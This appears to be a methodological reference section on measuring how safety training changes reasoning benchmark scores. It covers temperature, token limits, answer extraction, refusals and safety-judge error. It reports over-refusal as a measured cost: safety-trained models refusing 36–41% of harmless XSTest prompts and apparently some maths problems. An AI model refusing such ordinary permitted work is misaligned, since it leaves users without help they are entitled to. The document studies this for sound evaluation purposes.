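Not every model does worse at temperature zero. In the same study, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which writes much shorter solutions, had greedy averages within 1.7 points of their sampled ones. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the chat model Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at a temperature of 0.6. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did slightly better on a logic test when sampled. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 35.7% at temperature zero and 13.9% at temperature 1 on a task of writing out and rebuilding nested expressions. *Light-R1* (2025) notes that models with long chains of thought usually do better with sampling. Their makers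 typically recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, although in theory they should be identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests are in a batch. The change is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can affect which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

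Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran two chat models five times on each of 876 harmful prompts at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses all five times on 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. Those responses had at most 512 tokens. A solution to an AIME problem can be dozens of times longer, so there are many more chances for a near-tie between the top tokens.

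Runs that produce different text can still get the same score. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that mathematics scores varied less at temperature zero than at other temperatures, though they still varied. On longer tasks, temperature zero can lose this advantage. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two different programs to connect the model to the code. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature zero and 0.7 to 1.5 at the temperatures the models' makers suggest. In one pair of greedy runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose "search" in one run and "check" in the other. It failed the task in the first run and solved it in the second.

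### SafeChain's AIME scores

The SafeChain paper shows how greedy decoding can affect a safety tax estimate. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their before-and-after tests. They tested two of DeepSeek's distilled models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (R1-7B) and a Llama model with 8 billion (R1-8B). The last column of the table gives the scores DeepSeek published for the original models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for which it sampled 64 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

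| Model | Original, greedy | After SafeChain training, greedy | Original, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 40.0 (12 of 30) | 33.3 (10 of 30) | 55.5 |
| R1-8B | 16.7 (5 of 30) | 43.3 (13 of 30) | 50.4 |

R1-8B's starting score on AIME was 34 points below the 50.4% that DeepSeek published for the same model. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the gap. By a calculation made for this reference, a model with a true pass@1 of 50.4% would solve five or fewer of the thirty problems in fewer than one in 5,000 sampled runs. The same safety data appeared to make the other model slightly worse at AIME and R1-8B much better. Even after its apparent improvement of 26.7 points, though, R1-8B scored lower than the original model does with sampling.

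R1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 86.6 to 83.2 after the same training, which is also evidence against a real improvement. A model is unlikely to become so much better at hard competition problems while getting worse at easier ones. The original model's greedy score on MATH-500 was only 2.5 points below DeepSeek's sampled score, so the problem was mainly with AIME. This fits the finding that models loop more on harder problems.

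The coding results also suggest that looping lowered the AIME scores. Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for repeated tokens on the coding tests, because repetition was worse there, but not on the mathematics tests. Both original models scored within 2 points of DeepSeek's sampled results on LiveCodeBench, where the penalty applied, but fell far short on AIME, where it didn't. The two LiveCodeBench evaluations may have used different sets of problems. A short token limit or a failure to extract answers could also have lowered the AIME scores, but looping is the most likely cause.

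A drop in looping could produce the whole gain. Suppose R1-8B solves 50.4% of the problems on which it does not loop, and none of the others. If it loops on 67% of problems before safety training and 14% afterwards, its greedy score rises from 16.7 to 43.3, even though its accuracy on problems where it does not loop stays the same. A starting rate of 67% would not be unusual, given what Pipis and colleagues measured. The SafeChain examples are complete responses from a larger DeepSeek model, so training on them may well have taught R1-8B to finish its answers.

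In the same model, the greedy score can rise despite a safety tax. Suppose safety training lowered the success rate without looping from 50.4% to 45%, and the looping rate fell to 4%. The greedy score would be 43.2, a gain of more than 26 points despite that 5.4-point loss.

R1-7B's result is inconclusive. Its greedy starting score of 40.0 is about two standard deviations below the 52.3 ± 6.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for single sampled runs, which could be due to unlucky greedy outputs or a milder case of looping. Chance could easily produce the fall from twelve solved problems to ten. To learn whether SafeChain training changed either model's ability at AIME, researchers would need to score the models before and after training with many sampled answers per problem.

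### When training moves the best temperature

If safety training changes the temperature at which a model works best, testing the original and safety-trained versions at the same temperature can produce an apparent safety tax, even without greedy decoding.

In the formula for token probabilities, multiplying every score zⱼ by a constant c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. If training multiplied every score by 1.5, the trained model at temperature 0.6 would behave exactly like the original at 0.4. Suppose the original scores 50% at 0.6 and 46% at 0.4. Testing both models at 0.6 would then show a safety tax of 4 points, even though the trained model has lost no ability, since at 0.9 it would behave exactly like the original at 0.6.

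Real training also changes which tokens a model prefers, so the shift will never be this simple. But fine-tuning on a set of similar responses could plausibly make a model more confident. Training could also make loops more or less common, which would change the lowest temperature at which the model works well.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the choice of temperature can reverse a comparison between a model and its fine-tuned version. They tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version fine-tuned for coding. With one of the two connecting programs, the fine-tuned model scored 19.2% at temperature zero, compared with 22.3% for the original. At the temperatures their developers recommend, 1.0 for the fine-tuned model and 0.6 for the original, the scores were 34.4% and 23.9%. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so run-to-run noise cannot account for the reversal. Anyone who tested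 the pair only with greedy decoding and this program would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model worse. With the other program, the fine-tuned model scored higher at both settings. The same kind of reversal could happen after safety training.

### Tuned or fixed settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, keeping them fixed across tests, and comparing each model at its best. Their argument is strong when the question is whether a model has lost ability. If a loss disappears at another temperature, a developer can easily avoid it by changing the setting, so it hardly counts as a tax.

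Other papers favor one fixed temperature. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats temperature as part of the test protocol, because papers that use different temperatures are hard to compare. It found that a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B scored 60.6% at temperature zero and 65.0% at 0.6, while its rate of looping fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept greedy decoding for its main results, even though sampling improved both its model and the original, for reproducibility and to avoid overstating its model's performance. A fixed setting also shows what happens if a company swaps in the safety-trained model and changes nothing else.

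Tuning the temperature can also inflate the reported score. If researchers try eleven temperatures on the same thirty problems and report the best score, they partly select for luck. If all eleven temperatures are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be too high by about 2.5 points on average with ten runs at each temperature, and by about 8 points with one run at each, according to a calculation made for this reference.

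When researchers tune both models in the same way, these biases roughly cancel in the difference. Tuning only the safety-trained model can hide a real tax, while tuning only the original can produce a false one. Researchers can do the latter unintentionally, because they often run a new safety-trained checkpoint with the settings that the original model's developer recommended for the original.

Researchers can avoid most of the bias by choosing each model's settings on other problems, such as older AIME papers, and then scoring the models on the test with newly sampled answers. Better still, they can report two comparisons, one with both models at the original model's recommended setting and one with each model at its own tuned setting. If both show a loss of similar size, the setting probably did not cause it. If only the shared setting shows a loss, safety training may have changed which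 settings the model needs rather than how well it can reason. Greedy decoding is a poor choice for the shared setting when the models write long chains of thought, because the scores can then depend more on how often the models get stuck repeating text than on how well they reason.

### Temperature and refusals

Temperature changes safety scores too, though less predictably. Jiang and colleagues found that R1-7B and R1-8B became less safe as the temperature rose, while top-p made little difference. The clearest example is R1-7B's Safe@K, which fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Safe@K is the share of harmful prompts on which all K responses are safe, and K is normally five.

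Part of that fall may come from more varied responses. If a model answers every harmful prompt safely 80% of the time, five independent responses to a prompt are all safe only 33% of the time. If its five responses to each prompt were identical, as they nearly are with greedy decoding, Safe@K would be 80%. The average share of safe responses better measures whether the model itself has become less safe, and it barely changed for these two models between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.6. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, it went from 36.4% to 35.3% for R1-7B and from 46.6% to 47.7% for R1-8B, although the sampled test used only 60 of the 310 prompts.

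Larsen tested four chat models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. In contrast to the earlier results, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the models may have been less coherent at that temperature rather than safer. Whether a higher temperature makes a model less safe therefore seems to depend on the model, the prompts and what the judge counts as unsafe.

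Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across the twenty combinations of temperature and seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all twenty responses 92.5% of the time. When the majority was taken from five responses at the same temperature, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These rates are somewhat inflated because the single response also counts toward the majority.

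Such disagreements matter less in a safety tax study, which needs the overall unsafe rate rather than individual labels. If 7.5% of 876 labels differed from the majority in random directions, the overall rate would typically move by only about 1 point. The high agreement at temperature zero means that one greedy response is a good guide to other greedy responses, but it does not show how often the model will comply when users run it at temperature 1 and can try again after a refusal.

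Researchers should measure reasoning and safety at the same temperature. A paper might report AIME accuracy from answers sampled at 0.6, where the model reasons well, and an unsafe rate from greedy decoding, which is repeatable and needs only one response per prompt. Suppose the model scores 55% on AIME at 0.6 and 40% at zero, and its unsafe rate is 27% at 0.6 and 20% at zero. Reporting 55% accuracy with a 20% unsafe rate would be misleading, since no single temperature gives both. Jiang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using greedy decoding for both measurements in their training comparison, but DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.6 for these models, so neither measurement reflects how most people would run them.

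## Token limits, answer extraction and refused problems

A model can reason correctly and still get no credit. The token limit may cut it off before it reaches an answer, the grading program may fail to find the answer, the prompt format may not suit the model, or the model may refuse a harmless problem. Most tests count all of these as wrong answers. Safety training can make each of them more or less common, so a score can fall even if the model reasons as well as before.

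### Token limits

Researchers limit how many tokens a model can write per problem, mainly to save computing time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model reached the limit on 59.2% of the problems and scored 51.6%. With 1,024 tokens, it reached the limit on 0.2% and scored 93.2%. Raising the limit to 4,096 changed only seven final answers.

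Models need far more tokens for harder problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the token limit for several reasoning models, including S1.1-7B (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1), and found that low limits reduced accuracy. Even the common limit of 32,768 tokens is sometimes too low for AIME. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of responses hit this limit on MATH-500, but 7% to 11% did on AIME for the four reasoning models tested. Cutting off 10% of responses can lower a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that long responses are more often wrong even when the model finishes them, so the actual drop is probably smaller.

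The token limit can distort the measured safety tax because safety training often changes how much a model writes, so the limit affects the original and safety-trained models differently. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 7,554 tokens per GPQA Diamond response before safety training, 5,105 after training on SafeChain, and 3,449 after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the original model would run out on many problems that the STAR-1 version would finish, which could hide a real tax or even make it look like a gain. A limit could also exaggerate the tax if safety training makes responses longer, as SafeChain training did for Qwen3-32B, whose average GPQA response grew from 5,151 to 5,589 tokens.

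*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows how large this bias could be. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.4 to 31.9. Two versions of the model trained to write less scored 61.0 and 62.3 with about as many tokens.

Running out of tokens is a real failure if the product has the same limit or the model is stuck in an endless loop, but it is an artifact of the test if users would let the model finish.

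### Answer extraction

A program has to find the final answer in the model's response. Verma scored the same saved Qwen3-8B responses with three extraction rules and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The lowest-scoring rule looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", and often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both are scored with the same answer-extraction rule. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared extraction methods on GSM8K in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. With one standard rule, Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% and a much smaller DeepSeek model scored 85.1%. They then gave each model its own response again, followed by the word "Answer:", and scored what it wrote next. With this method, which they call answer regeneration, Qwen3-32B scored 95.0% and the smaller model 91.1%, so the earlier 52-point gap came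 from how the models presented their answers.

Safety training can also change how a model presents its answers, especially if the training examples end in prose refusals rather than marked answers. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that most extraction failures on competition mathematics happened because the model left out the box for its final answer. Capable models can also lose points when extraction fails. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K with automatic extraction and 95.5% when people read the answers.

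A missing box around a correct answer is a problem for users whose software has to extract the answer, but not for people who read the response themselves. A better parser or a clearer instruction may fix it.

### Prompt formats and test frameworks

Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three formats: a mathematics instruction inside the template, the template with only the question, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with both the instruction and the template, and worst with the bare question. Some base models, which have had no chat training, may do better without a template. Researchers who use one template for safety training and another for testing may therefore measure the effect of the mismatch rather than a loss of ability.

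Test frameworks package a template, the software that runs the model and an extraction rule. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME 2024 in two frameworks, with the same hardware, sampling settings and three seeds. S1.1-7B scored 22.2 in lighteval and 17.7 in evalchemy, while DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6 in both. The 4.5-point difference for S1.1-7B may partly be noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.2 points between single runs of this model. With that much variation, two three-run averages would differ by 4.5 points or more about one time in twelve by chance, according to a calculation made for this report. Still, a researcher who tested the original model in one framework and the safety-trained model in another could easily report a tax of this size where none exists.

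Larger mismatches are easier to spot. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, Verma's Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers. It scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the scorer instead compared the probabilities of the answer letters at a position where the template did not reliably put them. The same kind of mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6.

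### Refusals and missing reasoning

A model that refuses an ordinary problem fails the user, but the refusal is not evidence that the model could not have solved it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 1.6% of them, the version trained on STAR-1 refused 36.4%, and one trained with SafePath, which teaches the model to begin by thinking about safety, refused 41.2%. Refusals are probably much rarer on AIME, where almost nothing sounds dangerous, but GPQA includes chemistry and biology questions that a cautious model might well refuse.

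Fine-tuning can also make a model skip its reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers without chains of thought. They classified each response's reasoning as valid, empty, missing or truncated, and computed accuracy separately for responses with valid reasoning. In several settings this accuracy stayed high while the share of such responses fell sharply, so the models could apparently still reason well but did so less often.

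That is a real loss for anyone who uses the model unmodified, though developers may be able to reverse it with little effort. Accuracy on the remaining responses can overstate the model's ability if it keeps reasoning mainly on easier problems. The categories would also miss the shortened reasoning that DirectRefusal training is likely to cause, because a single sentence such as "I should not answer this question!" counts as valid reasoning. Researchers should therefore record reasoning length too.

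### The DGR study

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026) reported one of the largest falls in reasoning scores after safety training. The researchers trained one copy of s1.1-7B on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and another on the same examples after s1.1-7B had rewritten them in its own words, a method called distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). They ran the reasoning tests in the widely used lm-evaluation-harness framework, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and a limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. *ThinkSafe*, published a month earlier, allowed 32,768 tokens. The table gives the scores in percent, and its first row shows the chat model from which s1.1-7B was made. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test.

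| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 19.2 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| s1.1-7B | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 |
| s1.1-7B after original DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| s1.1-7B after rewritten DirectRefusal | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 |

The fall from 81.4 to 10.2 on MATH-500 may reflect missed answers rather than a near-total loss of mathematical ability. The same table lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at only 19.2, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1 ± 1.2, and chance cannot explain a 58-point gap on 500 problems. The two studies agree closely on s1.1-7B, at 81.4 and 80.8, so the DGR setup seems to have scored that model correctly while missing most of the correct answers from its parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

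The token limit is an unlikely cause, because ordinary chat models rarely need 5,000 tokens for these problems and s1.1-7B, which writes more, did well under the same limit. A mismatch in the prompt or in answer extraction is more likely. Huang and colleagues used the same framework and may have had a milder version of this problem. They reported a MATH-500 score of 65.2 for the 32-billion-parameter parent of their main model, which is lower than the score Hochlehnert and colleagues reported for the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

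Some of the other scores are too low for poor reasoning to explain. After training on R1-ACT, another safety dataset, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Many responses must have contained no answer the grader could read. The answer section is empty in R1-ACT's harmful examples, which make up about 90% of the dataset, and the model may have learned to leave it empty on other questions too.

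The DirectRefusal model's score of 10.2 on MATH-500 is therefore not a reliable measure of its mathematical ability. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure is right, the grader recognized only about a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct answers. If it recognized the same share of the DirectRefusal model's correct answers, that model's true score would be about 41%, by a calculation made for this reference. That would still be about 40 points below the original model's score.

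The discrepancy does not show that the collapse was only an artifact. If training had merely returned the model to its parent's way of answering, the model should have scored about as well as the parent in the same setup, but it scored far lower on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The share of XSTest prompts it did not refuse also fell from 100% to 49.8%. The paper attributes the low word overlap between the trained model's MATH-500 responses and the original model's to repeated safety phrases, which suggests that the trained model also refused some mathematics problems. The paper does not count these refusals.

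The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to distribution shift, meaning that the safety examples are unlike anything the model would write, so training on them pulls it away from its usual way of reasoning. Two experiments support this. Raising the number of original examples from 100 to 600 made the trained model's responses less similar to those of the original model and lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. With the total held at 600 examples, increasing the share that was rewritten from none to all made the responses more similar again and raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, yet one gives 16.4% and the other 29.0%, so the individual results are uncertain, though the trends are much larger than that difference.

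Rewriting clearly helped, and average safety fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. In the paper's printed example, the rewritten thought is still a single short sentence, so the shortness of the examples probably does not explain the whole collapse. But the experiments do not show whether the model reasoned worse, refused, skipped the reasoning or left out the final answer. Distribution shift could have caused any of these failures, since they are all unlike the original model's responses.

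The size of the loss is uncertain for larger models too. The DGR study reports that s1.1-32B fell from 92.6 to 74.4 on MATH-500 after training on the original DirectRefusal data. Huang and colleagues used the same data and very similar training settings but reported a fall from 91.6 to 48.8. The starting scores are close, so either the training runs turned out very differently or one setup missed many of the trained model's answers.

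### Finding the cause of a lower score

Researchers can separate these explanations by saving every response and giving it one label: correct, wrong, truncated, unparsed (finished but with no readable answer) or refused. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) similarly counts wrong answers, extraction failures and failed runs separately. Because the five shares add up to 100%, any fall in the correct share equals the net rise in the other four. The example below uses invented percentages.

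| Outcome | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong | 14 | 16 |
| Truncated | 4 | 3 |
| Unparsed | 2 | 12 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 |

The score falls by 20 points, but only 2 of those points come from wrong answers. Some of the truncated and unparsed responses might also have been wrong, so the next step is to resolve them.

When responses are truncated, researchers should raise the token limit for both models until few responses reach it and scores stop rising. To save computing time, they can continue each truncated response from where it stopped. Restarting it instead would give the model a second chance only on problems it had failed. Researchers should not drop truncated responses, because these tend to come from harder problems and excluding them can inflate accuracy. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), dropping them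 would have raised GPT-5's accuracy on a binary addition task by as much as 58 percentage points at some problem sizes.

For unparsed responses, researchers should rescore all the saved text from both models with a second extractor and read the cases where the two extractors disagree. Answer regeneration is a useful second method, but the model sometimes gives a different answer from the one it already stated, and it can produce an answer from reasoning it never finished. Another good check is to run a model with a well-established score through the same setup. The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct row served this purpose in the DGR study, although the paper did not discuss the model's low score.

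Suppose that in the example, the second extractor recovers correct answers from the unparsed responses worth 1 of 2 points before training and 9 of 12 after it, and that a higher token limit adds 2 correct points before and 1 after. The scores become 83 and 70, so the loss is 13 points rather than 20, and refusals account for up to 9 of those 13. The refusals are part of the safety tax, but developers would address them by adding harmless examples to the safety data rather than by training more on mathematics.

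## How the safety judge changes the apparent trade-off

Developers usually weigh a loss of reasoning ability against the gain in safety, so an error in the safety score distorts the apparent trade-off even when the reasoning score is exact. Such errors are common and vary between judges.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is refusal string matching, in which a program labels a response safe if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it mislabels safe answers that explain a danger without refusing, as well as harmful answers that contain an apology.

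Moderation classifiers, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard models, sort text by a list of hazards. Fine-tuned judges like HarmBench's, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, are narrower and check whether the response carries out a particular harmful request. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes the HarmBench judge's instructions, under which vague or very short text does not count as harmful. The StrongREJECT judge, a smaller Gemma model, gives a score from 0 to 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as unsafe. Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model with their own definition of harm. This is the most flexible option, but changing the prompt in effect changes the judge, even if the model stays the same.

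Most judges label whatever text they receive, so researchers choose whether to include the chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues scored the thought and the answer together in their main results, but for DeepSeek's R1 models they also had Llama-Guard label each part separately. On StrongReject, it flagged 57.2% of the thoughts and 36.5% of the answers as unsafe. In 22.4% of responses, an unsafe thought came before a safe answer. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, the two rates were nearly equal, at 44.6% and 43.0%.

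Judging the whole response instead of only the answer can favor one kind of safety training over another. DirectRefusal's one-sentence thoughts give a judge almost nothing to flag, unlike SafeChain's long deliberations, so a judge that reads the whole response will tend to give DirectRefusal more credit than one that reads only the answer. When Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to skip its thinking, without any training, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. Part of that gain may come from the judge having no thoughts to flag, although the answers probably became safer too.

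Classifiers also label thoughts less accurately than answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on 5,000 responses from four reasoning models. The average F1 score was 66.3 for thoughts and 70.5 for answers. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe text and most of its flags are right. Versions of the same classifier differed widely. On answers, the first Llama Guard scored 34.7 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 66.0. The reference labels came mostly from a majority vote of three large language models, so these scores measure agreement with those models more than with people.

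### How judge errors change the price of safety

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of truly safe responses that it labels unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is π, then

observed unsafe rate = sπ + f(1 − π).

The first term counts the unsafe responses the judge correctly flags, and the second counts the safe ones it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship.

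Suppose safety training lowers the true unsafe rate from 60% to 20% and reduces reasoning accuracy by 4 points. The true trade-off is 4/40, or 0.10 points of reasoning accuracy lost per point of safety gained. The table shows the results we would get with two imperfect judges.

| Judge | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Fall | Price per point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.10 |
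| s = 0.90, f = 0.05 | 56 | 22 | 34 | 0.12 |
| s = 0.70, f = 0.20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

With the weaker judge, the same training appears to cost twice as much per point of safety. Subtracting the formula for the trained model from the formula for the original shows why:

observed fall = (s − f) × true fall.

The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, is 0.85 for the first imperfect judge and 0.50 for the second. If an imperfect judge's error rates stay the same before and after training, it makes the fall in harmful responses look smaller and so overstates the accuracy lost per point of safety gained. When one such judge scores two training recipes, it inflates this figure by the same factor for both, so their ratio is still right. The ratio may be wrong when the figures come from papers that use different judges.

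False positives also set a minimum for the observed rate. A model that never gave an unsafe response would still score 20% with the weaker judge, and further safety training could not lower that score.

### Error rates of real judges

Jiang and colleagues chose their judge with a small pilot study. They collected 360 responses from six reasoning models to 60 StrongReject prompts and labeled each one safe, unsafe or unsure. They dropped the unsure cases, which left 272. The judges' accuracy ranged from 70.2% for string matching to 88.2% for Llama-Guard.

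Each judge's two error rates are reconstructed here from the accuracy, F1 score and correlation with human labels reported in the paper, because accuracy alone does not determine them. Only one set of whole-number counts fits all of these figures for all four judges, with 128 unsafe and 144 safe responses. The reconstruction assumes that F1 treats "unsafe" as the class to detect, which fits the share of responses that Llama-Guard flags elsewhere in the paper. The last column applies each judge's reconstructed rates to the true fall of 40 points.

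| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 70.2% | 46% (59 of 128) | 8% (12 of 144) | 15 |
| OpenAI moderation | 80.5% | 74% (95 of 128) | 14% (20 of 144) | 24 |
| HarmBench judge | 80.9% | 60% (77 of 128) | 1% (1 of 144) | 24 |
| Llama-Guard | 88.2% | 77% (99 of 128) | 2% (3 of 144) | 30 |

A 4-point reasoning loss would then seem to be a loss of 0.13 points per point of safety gained with Llama-Guard and 0.26 with string matching. OpenAI's moderation service and the HarmBench judge are about equally accurate and would show about the same fall, but they make different mistakes. The measured rate would fall from 50% to 26% with the moderation service and from 36% to 13% with the HarmBench judge. If two papers each used one of these judges, anyone comparing their final rates would wrongly conclude that the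 model scored by the HarmBench judge was much safer.

These error rates are probably too low, because the pilot left out the 88 responses that people found hard to label. If Llama-Guard did no better than chance on those, its accuracy on all 360 responses would be about 79%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, reached a much bleaker result. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models, most of them to prompts altered to get around the models' refusals. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge, did little better than chance on average. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

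The choice of responses that people labeled helps reconcile the two studies. In the audit, people labeled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had classified as harmful, and they agreed with it on 1,437, or 22% (the paper misprints this as 78%). This selection removes most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. If a judge is right on 98% of easy responses and 55% of hard ones, and 30% of responses are hard, its overall accuracy is 85%, close to Llama-Guard's in the pilot. The near-chance accuracy in the audit therefore applies to difficult cases, not to a whole safety test. However, safety training may well produce more of these cases, such as partial answers wrapped in warnings.

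Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. One judge in the audit labeled 54% of all responses correctly, but only 17% of those that the other three all mislabeled.

### Correcting the unsafe rate

Solving the misclassification formula for the true rate gives

estimated true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. For the weaker judge in the first example, the correction turns 50% into (50 − 20)/0.5 = 60% and 30% into (30 − 20)/0.5 = 20%. This recovers the true fall of 40 percentage points.

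To estimate s and f, researchers need a calibration set of responses labeled by both people and the judge. It must include responses the judge called safe, so that researchers can count the unsafe ones it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lacks labels for those responses, so it multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed cases. Precision also changes with the true rate. For the weaker judge, it is 84% before safety training and 47% after, even though s and f stay the same. Researchers therefore can't measure precision on the original model and reuse it for the trained one.

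The correction also magnifies noise, because it divides by s − f. On the 310 prompts of StrongReject, the corrected fall would have a standard error of about 4.3 points with the better judge and 7.7 with the weaker one. This calculation, made for this report, assumes that all responses are independent and that the error rates are known exactly. In practice researchers have to estimate those rates, which adds more noise.

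*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method requires s to be larger than f, so the judge must do better than guessing. The method also fails when the judge reports no unsafe responses, because the judge may be missing every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people label some responses independently. This problem matters most after strong refusal training, which often brings unsafe rates close to zero.

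### When training changes the judge's errors

The correction fails if the judge makes different errors on the original model and the safety-trained one. Suppose training only teaches a model to open its harmful answers with a warning, so the true unsafe rate stays at 60%. If the warnings lower the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50, the observed rate falls from 56% to 32%. Correcting both figures with the original error rates gives 60% and 32%, an apparent 28-point safety gain even though the true rate did not change. This worry is realistic, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

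The judge can also make the safety gain look too small. Suppose the true unsafe rate falls from 60% to 20%, but the trained model now discusses the danger at length, which raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.25. The observed unsafe rate after training is 38%, and correcting it with the judge's pre-training error rates gives a fall of only 21 points. The estimated accuracy loss per point of safety gained is then 0.19 points instead of 0.10.

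*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates made the estimated gap between them less accurate. The judge graded whether answers to biology questions were correct, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety judge. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. After the shared correction, it was 33.0 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

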